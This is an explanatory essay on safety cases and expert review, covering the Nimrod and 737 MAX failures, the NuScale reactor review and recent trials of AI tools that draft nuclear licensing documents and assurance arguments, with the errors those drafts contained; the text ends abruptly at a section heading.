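# AI-written safety documents and the limits of expert review

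## What is a safety case, and what does reviewing one involve?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that wants to run the system usually writes it, and a qualified reviewer, often at a regulator, decides whether the argument holds. Some version of this process is used for reactors, air traffic control systems, railways and military equipment, and developers of large AI models have recently begun to write safety cases too. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for arguments that may concern properties other than safety, such as security or reliability.

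Safety cases originated in Britain, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates them to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The regulator stopped checking plants against fixed rules and instead set a goal that the operator had to argue it met, on the theory that the people who build a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe. Offshore oil adopted the practice after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they concede that critics have found little robust evidence that it works, and that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that came to light after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

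The change also made the reviewer's job harder. An inspector can tick off compliance with a rule, but somebody has to understand an argument.

### A small example

Suppose a company wants to run a wheeled robot that carries boxes around a warehouse where people also work. (The robot and its numbers are invented.) The company has identified two hazards: the robot could hit someone, and its battery could catch fire while charging. It has one piece of evidence for each. Its safety case then looks like this:

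| Part | In the warehouse robot's safety case | Shape in GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is acceptably safe to carry boxes in this warehouse while people work there | Rectangle ("goal") |
| Argument | Take each identified hazard in turn and show that it is under control | Parallelogram ("strategy") |
| Claim about hazard 1 | The robot will stop before it hits a person | Rectangle |
| Evidence for it | Report of 200 braking trials; the robot stopped short of a dummy every time | Circle ("solution") |
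| Claim about hazard 2 | The battery will not catch fire while charging | Rectangle |
| Evidence for it | Laboratory report; the charger cut the power whenever the battery overheated | Circle |

A claim is what the company asserts, evidence is the test results, analyses or records it relies on, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The right-hand column is from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a format that presents the argument as a tree, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) call it the most used graphical notation for assurance cases in *LLMs as Judges*. GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond for any branch the writers have not yet developed. Many safety cases are still plain prose, in which cross-references interrupt the argument and gaps are harder to see.

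A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Suppose the warehouse's accident book shows that the robot ran into a worker's ankle last month. Engineers call this a rebutting defeater because it counts directly against the claim that the robot stops in time. Now suppose there was no accident, but the company ran all 200 trials on dry concrete, while the floor by the loading dock is often wet. The wet floor is an undercutting defeater because the claim may still be true, but the trials give little reason to believe it near the dock.

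*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole argument and its body of evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises both at a given moment. Officials sign the report; the MOD's position is that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself, which may be held in several places. For the robot, a two-page report might summarise a cabinet full of trial logs and laboratory readings.

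### Who writes, who reviews and what acceptance permits

In British defence, a contractor often writes the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence (MOD) project buying the equipment owns it. A project safety committee reads the report, as does an independent safety auditor if the project has appointed one. An official with formally delegated responsibility then signs it. The MOD gives each verb of approval a separate meaning. Someone who "agrees" a report confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. Someone who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who "authorises" it releases it and accepts responsibility. Acceptance supports the next milestone, such as user trials, production or entry into service, but does not transfer responsibility for safety from the project to the regulator.

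UK aviation separates the writer from the reviewer more clearly. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2021), a service provider that wants to change its system must first write a safety case for the change. The authority reviews only the riskier cases, which it selects by considering how much harm the change could do and how likely the document is to contain errors. If it selects a case, the provider may not put the change into operation until the authority approves. Otherwise, the provider can go ahead once it has followed its own approved procedures and produced a valid safety case.

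American nuclear regulation uses different terms for a similar exchange. NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify its first design. The NRC's staff and a separate advisory committee on reactor safeguards both reviewed the application. The NRC then certified the design by issuing a regulation, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). A company that wants to build and operate the reactor can now refer to that regulation in its application.

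Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no settled arrangement for safety cases yet. The developer writes the case, and the reviewers may be its own staff, outside evaluators or a government institute. Acceptance usually informs the company's own decision to release a model, which makes it very different from a reactor licence. According to Habli and colleagues, most work on these cases focuses on claims about whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and whether its developer can control it. These claims concern the model in isolation, without the "stated setting" that the older tradition requires. Habli and colleagues regard that as a gap, since harm depends on where and how people use the model.

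### What a reviewer has to do

Checking a safety case involves at least four separate activities, and some take far more effort than others.

The reviewer has to work out what the company claims and whether the conclusion follows from the steps. For the robot this takes a minute. In a long prose document it can take most of the effort, and specialists call it "industrial archaeology" because the reviewer must dig the argument out before judging it. Yu and colleagues describe how this pushes reviewers into superficial rounds that deal with presentation but not with the structure and content of the argument. They also describe a four-stage review method by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, which the GSN standard has adopted. The reviewer first understands the argument, then checks that the notation is well formed, then checks that the argument is expressed fully enough to assess, and only then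 criticises it.

The reviewer also has to open the cited evidence. A file cited as "report of 200 braking trials" might concern an earlier version of the robot, or contain only 20 trials. Checking this is slow more than difficult, at least until the reviewer has to interpret what is in the file.

Judging whether the evidence supports the claim takes expertise. The wet floor is one example, and the number of trials is another. If the robot stopped in all 200 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence calculation. At that rate, a robot that meets people a thousand times a day would fail to stop about fifteen times a day. The report is genuine and correctly cited, but it is far too weak to support the claim. A reviewer who knows some statistics will see this quickly. Finding other weaknesses requires knowledge of the system,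 which puts the reviewer at a disadvantage because the developers nearly always know it better.

The last task is to look for hazards that the document omits. Suppose the robot stops wherever it is when its battery runs flat, and one of its routes passes the fire exit. The robot could block the exit, but the safety case does not mention this. Every sentence in it may be true, both pieces of evidence may be sound, and the argument still works as stated, since it covers each *identified* hazard. Rereading the document will not reveal the missing hazard, so the reviewer needs something from outside it, such as experience of other warehouses, a file of past incidents, an independent analysis, or a walk around the building.

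Reading a safety case can at least give a reviewer grounds for suspicion. Companies often look for hazards in structured workshops and record who attended. For an air traffic control system, a reviewer would expect the attendees to include controllers, engineers and human factors specialists. If only software engineers attended the robot's workshop, the reviewer has good reason to distrust the list of hazards, but still does not know about the fire exit.

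Regulators differ in how far they let a reviewer go beyond the submission. The Civil Aviation Authority tells its assessors to do no independent verification; if the case needs such evidence, the provider must obtain it. Assessors judge the submitted case and the provider's answers to their questions, but they may rebut it using expert knowledge or information they have acquired independently, which allows them to raise a hazard the case omits. The American reviewers of NuScale's reactor design went further. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes how staff sent formal questions, audited the company's records and ran their own confirmatory analyses. They tracked 29 "highly challenging issues". NuScale was still testing and redesigning parts of the reactor during the review, so the application as filed described a somewhat different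 reactor from the one that emerged. One reason for the design changes was the possibility that boron, which damps the chain reaction, could shift during emergency cooling and allow the reaction to restart.

### How large the work is

The Civil Aviation Authority calls a complete assessment "impractical" in a 208-page guide. People often cite two figures to show why, but both have changed slightly as they have been repeated.

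The first concerns air traffic control. Yu and colleagues repeat, from an earlier paper, that the safety case for such a system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. The figure comes from *Safety Case Development as an Information Modelling Problem* (2009) by Robert Lewis, who worked for a British company called IntelleQ. Lewis wrote that a large system typically leads to "at least 500 pages with some 400 referenced documents", many of which have references of their own. This is a practitioner's estimate, and Lewis did not name a particular safety case or report a count. He also estimated that navigating a single thread of argument can take many minutes, and that understanding it together with its evidence may take hours. Even at one hour for each of the 400 documents, a reviewer would need ten full working weeks to look through them all once.

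The other figure is for NuScale and comes from *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for testing an AI drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory. It puts the NRC's review at over 250,000 staff hours and "the evaluation of approximately two million pages". That many hours is about 125 people working for a year. Both numbers come from *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021), a letter to the NRC from Thomas Bergman, NuScale's vice president for regulatory affairs. But Bergman wrote that the pages were "made available for review or audit", which does not mean that anyone read them all. He was also complaining that parts of the review were unnecessarily burdensome, so the applicant's numbers are best treated as rough estimates.

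The application itself was much shorter than two million pages. NuScale put it at over 12,000 pages in an August 2020 statement carried by Business Wire. That works out at roughly 20 hours of review per page, though those hours also covered audits, meetings and changes to the design. NuScale also said that developing the information behind the application took over 2 million hours of labour, or about eight hours for every hour of review. Most of that labour was presumably engineering, which no drafting tool replaces, but the amount of work also meant that nobody could submit such an application casually.

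NuScale's design was the first small modular reactor that the NRC had reviewed, and later reviews need not take as long. Power Magazine reported in *NuScale's 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order* that the agency approved the company's second, more powerful design in less than two years and at a lower cost than expected. Familiarity helps when the same people see a similar design again, but it does not help much with a stream of new documents about unfamiliar systems.

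Writing a long safety document has become cheap. Qualified reading has not.

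## Were safety documents too long before language models?

Safety documents were already too long for many of their readers in the 2000s, when people wrote every page. The best-recorded example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. It took nearly four years to produce, and one of the organisations that approved its reports had not read them.

### The Nimrod safety case

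On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 was flying a mission over Afghanistan with twelve crew and two passengers. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the aircraft had just taken on 22,000 pounds of fuel in mid-air. About 90 seconds later, the crew received two warnings almost at once, of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the aircraft lost pressure within a minute and the pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

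Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the loss for the Defence Secretary and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct hot enough to ignite it. That part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it. Engineers fitted the original duct in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the danger existed for years before anyone wrote a safety case.

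The safety case was the best chance to find it. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, which Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said the job was entirely outsourced to the manufacturer, but this simplifies his own findings. According to the Review's executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the ministry's own Nimrod team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

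BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave later told the nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

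The file therefore listed the fatal hazard as a numbered entry, but nobody had finished assessing it. A careful reader of the Nimrod reports would probably have noticed that the work was incomplete, even without knowing how the fire could start. In the warehouse example, by contrast, rereading the document would not reveal the blocked fire exit.

Length alone does not explain why nobody caught the errors in the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave blamed budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, as well as a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Pennington, who chaired a public inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of *E. coli* in South Wales, found that inspectors had made the same mistake with a butcher's hygiene plan, which was surely much shorter. They missed the butcher's claim to cool meat faster than was physically possible.

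### Padding, weak audits and seven traps

Haddon-Cave also listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. He complained that they were obscurely written, and that they were too long and repetitive, often because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not tell which hazards mattered most. Some were such routine compliance exercises that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared them. Auditors, who might have caught these problems, tended to check how a company had produced its safety case rather than whether the case was any good.

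Lord Cullen, the judge who had investigated the Piper Alpha explosion, had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, which killed 31 people. Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech summarises four of the criticisms in Cullen's report: safety cases were filling up with unnecessary detail, operators relied too heavily on outside experts to write them, companies wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulations, and audits were superficial. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

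Tim Kelly, whose four-stage review method appears above, listed seven safety-case traps in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), a short article published before Haddon-Cave's report. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reprints the list in guidance for its inspectors.

| Kelly's trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The writers explain away a known flaw because nobody wants to pay for a redesign |
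| Document-centric view | The team sets out to finish a document, not to make a convincing argument |
| Approximation to the truth | The writers claim that all identified hazards are under control and leave out the awkward details |
| Prescriptive safety case | The writers follow a routine and pile up detail that never becomes an argument |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the document again |
| Imbalance of skills | The organisation has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge one |
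| Illusion of pictures | Large coloured diagrams make both writers and readers overconfident |

Kelly thought the document-centric view was the most dangerous trap. Another trap, the imbalance of skills, bears most directly on review because critics were scarce well before anybody could generate text automatically. GSN diagrams could also be bloated, and Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

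### Two explanations

The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander offered one explanation in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017). They use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people more confidence than it should, given how little they can learn from it about the real danger.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90 per cent of the systems a company builds are safe, and that its audit passes 95 per cent of the safe ones. If the audit also passes 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, then the chance that a system which passes is safe is

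(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.905.

The audit has raised the probability of safety from 90 per cent to about 90.5 per cent. Managers who see a certificate after a month's work are likely to feel far more reassured than that increase warrants. If the audit passed only 10 per cent of dangerous systems, the same certificate would raise the probability to nearly 99 per cent. The audit's value as evidence depends on how much less likely a dangerous system is to pass than a safe one. An auditor who checks only that the company held a hazard workshop and filed the minutes will give the same answer whether or not the workshop missed something.

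The Nimrod handover fits this account well. BAE's staff concealed the open hazards and the other two parties had not read the reports properly, so the meeting would have gone much the same way if the aircraft had been safe. The hazard analysis fits less well because, despite its faults, it contained a visible sign of trouble, an unfinished entry for H73, which the approvers ignored.

The second explanation comes from American administrative law. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how excess information can give one party control over a regulator's decision. It focuses on rulemaking, especially pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency. When an agency drafts a rule, the law requires it to consider everything that interested parties submit, with almost no limit on the amount. Well-funded companies therefore send letters, technical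 comments, memoranda and petitions throughout the process. The company can then win without persuading anyone, because the agency's staff wear down and the public interest groups that might have pointed out what was irrelevant run out of money or expertise and stop taking part.

Wagner calls this "information capture". A company can cause it without any plot, just by being thorough, and it can happen even when officials are determined to resist. She attributes it to "filter failure", meaning that nobody requires the people submitting information to sort and condense it first. She doesn't think open government is the cause, although the reforms that opened up rulemaking also let in the excess information.

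Safety cases give the reviewer more protection than rulemaking does, because a regulator can usually send a poor case back and the applicant has to wait. Information capture also explains little about the Nimrod, where no regulator gave in after being overwhelmed by paperwork. But Wagner's point about filters still applies to safety cases, because a company that adds a hundred pages to a submission leaves somebody else to spend the hours reading them.

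Regulators may cause some of the excess. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports on a meeting in June 2026 of about 30 senior people from hazardous industries and their regulators. They described a system that adds new requirements without removing old ones. Different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and only the operator bears the consequences of guessing wrong, so writing too much may be the rational choice. Offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. The group was small and some of its members have an interest in lighter paperwork, but none of them argued for less regulation.

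### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shortening a document does not help if the important facts are in several places. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, convened a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel published its findings as the *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). Boeing had not submitted a traditional safety case, because American certification relies mainly on showing compliance with requirements, but the reviewers' problem was similar. The panel found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had described parts of it in different documents and to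 different groups at the FAA, and had not properly updated the documents when the design changed. FAA specialists therefore had trouble understanding what the system could do. The panel believed that if the specialists had fully understood it, they would probably have demanded a formal examination of its new way of using the aircraft's stabiliser.

The documentation was long as well as fragmented, so its length may have made things worse. But a reviewer could have read all of one of those documents and still not have understood MCAS. ONR warns its inspectors of a related problem in large nuclear safety cases. A company produces many documents, reviewers approve each one separately, and everyone then assumes that the whole case is sound.

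This makes one of Cullen's suggestions harder to apply. To stop rail safety cases from growing, he proposed that they state which methods the company had used and where to find the details. That shortens the main document, but someone still has to follow the references to the details. An air traffic control case with 400 supporting documents is already organised this way.

### The case for detail

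Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, provided that it shortened them and stopped outsourcing them. His six principles included "succinct" and "document-lite". He told the nuclear engineers that safety cases were "invaluable" for analysing risks. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to discourage writers from assuming from the start that the system was safe.

Several of his complaints would take more pages to fix. Writers described old aircraft as designed, ignored decades of wear and left out what pilots and mechanics knew. ONR lists both kinds of problem in nuclear safety cases. Some bury their main claims under pasted-in detail, while others omit plausible faults, treat human error superficially or lack evidence for their claims about equipment. A reactor safety case also has to cover start-up, shutdown, severe accidents and the other facilities on the site,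 which would not fit in ten pages.

It is useful to distinguish detail that supports a claim about a serious hazard from detail that only takes up room. *Safety Case Development*, a 1990s paper, warned that in large systems the volume of low-level analysis could obscure the main argument. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the Nimrod inquiry, gives more practical advice in *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual on safety cases for military aircraft. A single argument that covers everything can obscure the precautions for especially risky activities, so the manual suggests a separate module for activities such as air-to-air refuelling.

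*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) discusses why there is so little evidence that safety cases are worth their cost. Supporters rely mostly on interviews and accounts of successful projects, and critics argue that the money would be better spent on detailed technical standards. Habli and colleagues do not conclude that the method fails. Regulators cannot easily run the same aircraft programme with and without a safety case, and most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too.

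### What the cost of writing restrained

The cost of writing did little to keep safety documents short, and it gave consultants who had to justify an invoice a reason to make them longer. The Nimrod safety case showed that a large budget did not guarantee that the writers would be careful or that anyone would read the result.

Cost probably did limit how many safety cases organisations produced. If one takes four years and several hundred thousand pounds, a company cannot send a regulator a new version every month. This is an inference from the prices, because none of the inquiries counted submissions that were never made. The drawback was that safety cases were also expensive to update when the equipment aged or its use changed. Cheaper drafting could help, although the Hazards Forum participants gave another reason for the reluctance to revise: a new version reopens questions that the company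 and the regulator had already settled.

Safety cases might also work partly by making engineers understand their system better, a benefit that automation could remove. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest this as a hypothesis to investigate. If they are right, outsourcing had already removed part of the benefit for the Nimrod. BAE's staff did most of the writing. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in it, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

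## How cheap has it become to write a safety document?

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had produced a 208-page part of a reactor licence application in one day. The department estimates that a team of people typically needs four to six weeks for the same task. No other public figure shows such a large fall in drafting time. But the one day includes only the time spent generating the text, and people did a good deal of work before and after.

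### Converting one safety document into another

The Department of Energy has its own approval process for experimental reactors, but a company that wants to operate a reactor commercially has to apply to the NRC. The two agencies require much of the same information in different formats. The demonstration tested whether software could turn a document written for the department into one for the NRC. It used a hypothetical design from Idaho National Laboratory for a generic high-temperature gas reactor.

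The tool, Gordian, comes from a company named Everstar. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) lists its inputs as a safety analysis for the whole Idaho site, a preliminary analysis for the gas reactor, and another for the building that will house experimental reactors. Subject-matter experts had written all three. Gordian could also search the NRC's document archive and federal regulations.

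The tool then drafted the chapter by retrieval-augmented generation. Such systems split the source documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To write about the cooling system, for example, the tool finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request and passes them to a language model, which writes from them and cites them. The model is less likely to invent facts when it has the relevant text, but it still can.

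Experts also wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step of the drafting. The modules specified the contents of each section, matched the material to NRC requirements, and required the model to cite a source for what it wrote and check its own output. The one-day figure leaves out the expert time spent writing these modules, although a team could presumably reuse much of the work on the next application.

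An expert then assessed the chapter for accuracy, consistency, missing information and grammar. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of an engineering document, so the expert was calling the chapter a decent starting point. Neither the department nor Nuclear News said how many errors the expert found or how long the assessment took. At three minutes a page, reading 208 pages takes more than ten hours, so one person might take longer to read the chapter than Gordian took to write it.

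The tool also listed information that an NRC application would need but that the source documents did not contain. The spokesperson called the incomplete output "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool", which seems fair, since a preliminary analysis leaves many things undecided. A list of gaps is useful to a reviewer, and some of the human writers in Kelly's list of traps would have left it out. But the skill modules specified what each section had to contain, which made empty sections easy to spot. The demonstration did not test whether the tool could identify a hazard that no template mentions, such as the warehouse robot blocking the fire exit, which would be harder.

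### Safety limits and operating ranges

The spokesperson acknowledged one technical weakness. Gordian had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range.

Suppose the gas leaving a reactor core has a normal operating range of 700 to 750 °C. The reactor shuts down automatically at 800 °C, and engineers have shown that the fuel stays intact up to the safety limit of 900 °C. (These numbers are invented.) The reactor needs the gap between the operating range and the safety limit because sensors can be slightly wrong and the temperature may keep rising for a while after the shutdown begins.

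If the draft gives 900 °C as the top of the operating range, an engineer who relies on it could set the automatic shutdown above 900 °C, where the fuel may already be failing. The accident calculations would also no longer apply if they assumed that every accident starts at or below 750 °C. If the draft instead gives 750 °C as the safety limit, the mistake is safer but expensive, because a harmless rise to 760 °C becomes a violation.

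In both cases the number is real. A reviewer who follows the citation will find 900 °C at the cited place in the source document, and will catch the error only by understanding what the figure is for. The Department of Energy's announcement described Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred", but checking a number against its source does not show whether the draft uses it correctly.

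### Idaho's trial of Microsoft's tool

Idaho National Laboratory has published more detail about a different tool, Microsoft's Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. Under the plan by Sinha Roy and colleagues, which supplied the NuScale figures quoted earlier, the team would first upload source documents by hand, then connect the tool to a database, and finally let it draw on live engineering records. Experts would score the draft against a safety analysis that they had not worked on and that the Department of Energy had already approved. The team would then produce a version in another format, and department staff would conduct a mock review of it using the criteria for real submissions. The trial would succeed if the document met those criteria.

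The plan also contains the widely repeated projection that AI has "the potential" to cut both drafting time and regulatory review by "as much as 50%", but it includes no measurement to support that figure. The Department of Energy repeated the projection in March in almost the same words and credited it to "a recent study", which makes it sound more like a result.

Sinha Roy and colleagues' results, dated February 2026, cover a smaller test. The tool wrote one chapter, a general description of the plant and overview of the safety case. The template was new and had no public examples, so the team could not compare the chapter section by section with an approved document. It also reported no mock review. Nuclear safety analysts read the chapter and estimated that it could save about 50 per cent of the time needed to write the analysis by hand, but nobody timed one team with the draft and another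 without it. Sinha Roy and colleagues still call the saving "demonstrated". They have no result on review time, which the projection also covered.

The project team itself caught a wrong leak-rate limit, and the analysts found the other errors listed below. Correcting mistakes like these would be part of the remaining half of the work:

| In the AI-written text | The problem | What a reviewer needs to notice it |
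|---|---|---|
| A leak-rate limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second | The design document gives 5,500 | The design document |
| A thermal power of 600 megawatts | The test building takes reactors of up to 20 megawatts | Knowledge of the project |
| Boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems | The gas reactor's design does not rely on either | Knowledge of the reactor type |
| Fragments of conversation between AI agents | They should not be in the document | A quick read |

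The analysts also found the text too long. It went into detail in sections meant as overviews, repeated itself from one section to the next and used a lot of what they called "fluffy" language. Haddon-Cave blamed padding on consultants with invoices to justify, but in Idaho some of it came from the retrieval settings. When the team doubled the size of the source passages from 1,200 to 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), the tool repeated its account of the reactor building almost verbatim. When they lowered the threshold for relevance from 80 to 20 per cent, it added features such as decontamination facilities, which are common in nuclear plants but did not clearly come from the project's documents.

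Most of these errors are weak evidence about current models. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because newer models were not yet permitted on the government's secure cloud. The team therefore gave one subsection of the chapter to two later models and scored all three models out of five. GPT-4o averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 5 on every measure. Both newer models gave the correct leak rate.

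The newer models' drafts still needed an expert reader. GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Such an omission is harder to spot than a wrong number, because the reviewer has to know that the system should be there. Claude's description was much fuller, but the excerpt that Sinha Roy and colleagues quote as an example of its quality describes "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down if two of four channels signal a shutdown, and then lists only three channels. The team gave the passage full marks without comment. There may be a good explanation, or the discrepancy may come from the source documents, but a reviewer ought to ask about it.

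### Uptake since the spring

Other groups have extended automated drafting to similar paperwork. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested AI coding agents on sections of environmental impact statements, which American agencies often need for major federal projects. In June, PNNL (2026) called the results promising but said that the systems still required human oversight. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) goes beyond first drafts and demonstrates an automated cycle of regulator's questions and applicant's answers for one representative reactor subsystem. In the NuScale review, formal questions were one of the main ways NRC staff could make the company do more work. If software can answer them in minutes, each answer takes the applicant little work but still gives the reviewer another document to read.

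Language models are also being applied to the analyses that a safety case cites. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes a framework for medical devices, refers to earlier work on using them to derive safety requirements, complete hazard analyses and study how equipment can fail. Reviewers can therefore no longer assume that these analyses took more human effort than the safety case that summarizes them.

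Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has left the question of AI-written safety documents fairly open. It describes its rules as "technology neutral" in its 2024 policy on AI, and companies may adopt AI if they can justify it adequately. According to CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's summary of a report in New Civil Engineer, ONR was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments as part of a review of its assessment principles. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, lists generating safety cases among the possible uses of AI in the industry. In May 2026, ONR (2026) published findings from workshops on AI with ten organisations, but added that they "do not represent a formal regulatory position".

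The Nuclear Institute has proposed that the industry should have guidance on generative AI for technical documents and "safety case support". According to ONR's guide for inspectors, a site licence requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Whatever the new guidance permits, the licensee remains responsible for the safety case, whether an engineer, a consultant or a language model wrote it.

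### Models and safety arguments

The American trials mostly tested whether a model could describe a plant and rearrange existing analysis. Building an argument that a plant is safe is a different task, and researchers have usually studied it with small examples in GSN, the tree-shaped notation described earlier.

In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in patterns, which are reusable argument templates with blanks. A pattern for the warehouse robot might read "{system} is acceptably safe in {setting}", with a branch below it for each {hazard}. The researchers first rewrote the patterns as formal rules. The models generally followed the patterns but struggled with some of the relationships between their parts, and they performed worse than human experts. The researchers recommended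 that people and models share the work. Both models are now old, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

A later study, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, used a real system. Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the part of an open-source self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go, then had a language model recreate it. They concluded that combining human expertise with a model was promising. However, they gave the model sixteen artefacts from the manual work, such as lists of hazards and safety requirements, so people had already done much of the analysis before the model started.

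The same study shows how a flaw in that analysis can carry over into the safety argument. Odu and colleagues found possible malfunctions by putting the word "wrongly" in front of each of the component's five functions, as in "wrongly predicts the future position of an obstacle". Their list therefore has no entry for a prediction that is correct but arrives too late for the vehicle to brake. A model that follows the list exactly will write a tidy argument with the same omission. The researchers also had no access to live driving or simulation data, which they would have needed to analyse how later changes affected the safety case.

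### The NASA survey

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA, reviewed this research in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) and were not impressed. They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, including preprints, workshop papers and two theses. Seven proposed generating arguments, six generating defeaters and four translating arguments into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the idea worked.

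Some of those studies were quizzes. One group asked a model 13 questions about the notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and six more that required it to produce something. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online, so a model could do well by repeating them. Being able to draw a GSN diagram also doesn't show that a model can judge whether an aircraft is safe.

In other studies, researchers asked models to reproduce something people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and fully matched more than half of the human list. But the examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been recalling them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out most of what aviation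 standards require. Matching the human list is a good result only if the list was good, which the studies did not establish.

The remaining studies compared models or prompts with one another. Such comparisons can show which model works best, but not whether any is good enough. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was "no evidence" of an ability that extended to full safety arguments in any field, and that the tools remained experimental.

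They also doubted that the tools would save much money. They thought most of the cost of an assurance case came from gathering data and thinking, and that a company could not automate the thinking. "How much can you save by automating away some typing?" they asked. They worried that automation would make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and more tempting to skip. Supervising a machine's draft is also a different task from writing one, and nobody knew how well people did it. If a model mainly contributes familiar objections, a printed checklist of defeaters might work as well, and they wanted researchers to compare the two.

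### How well the argument about thinking has held up

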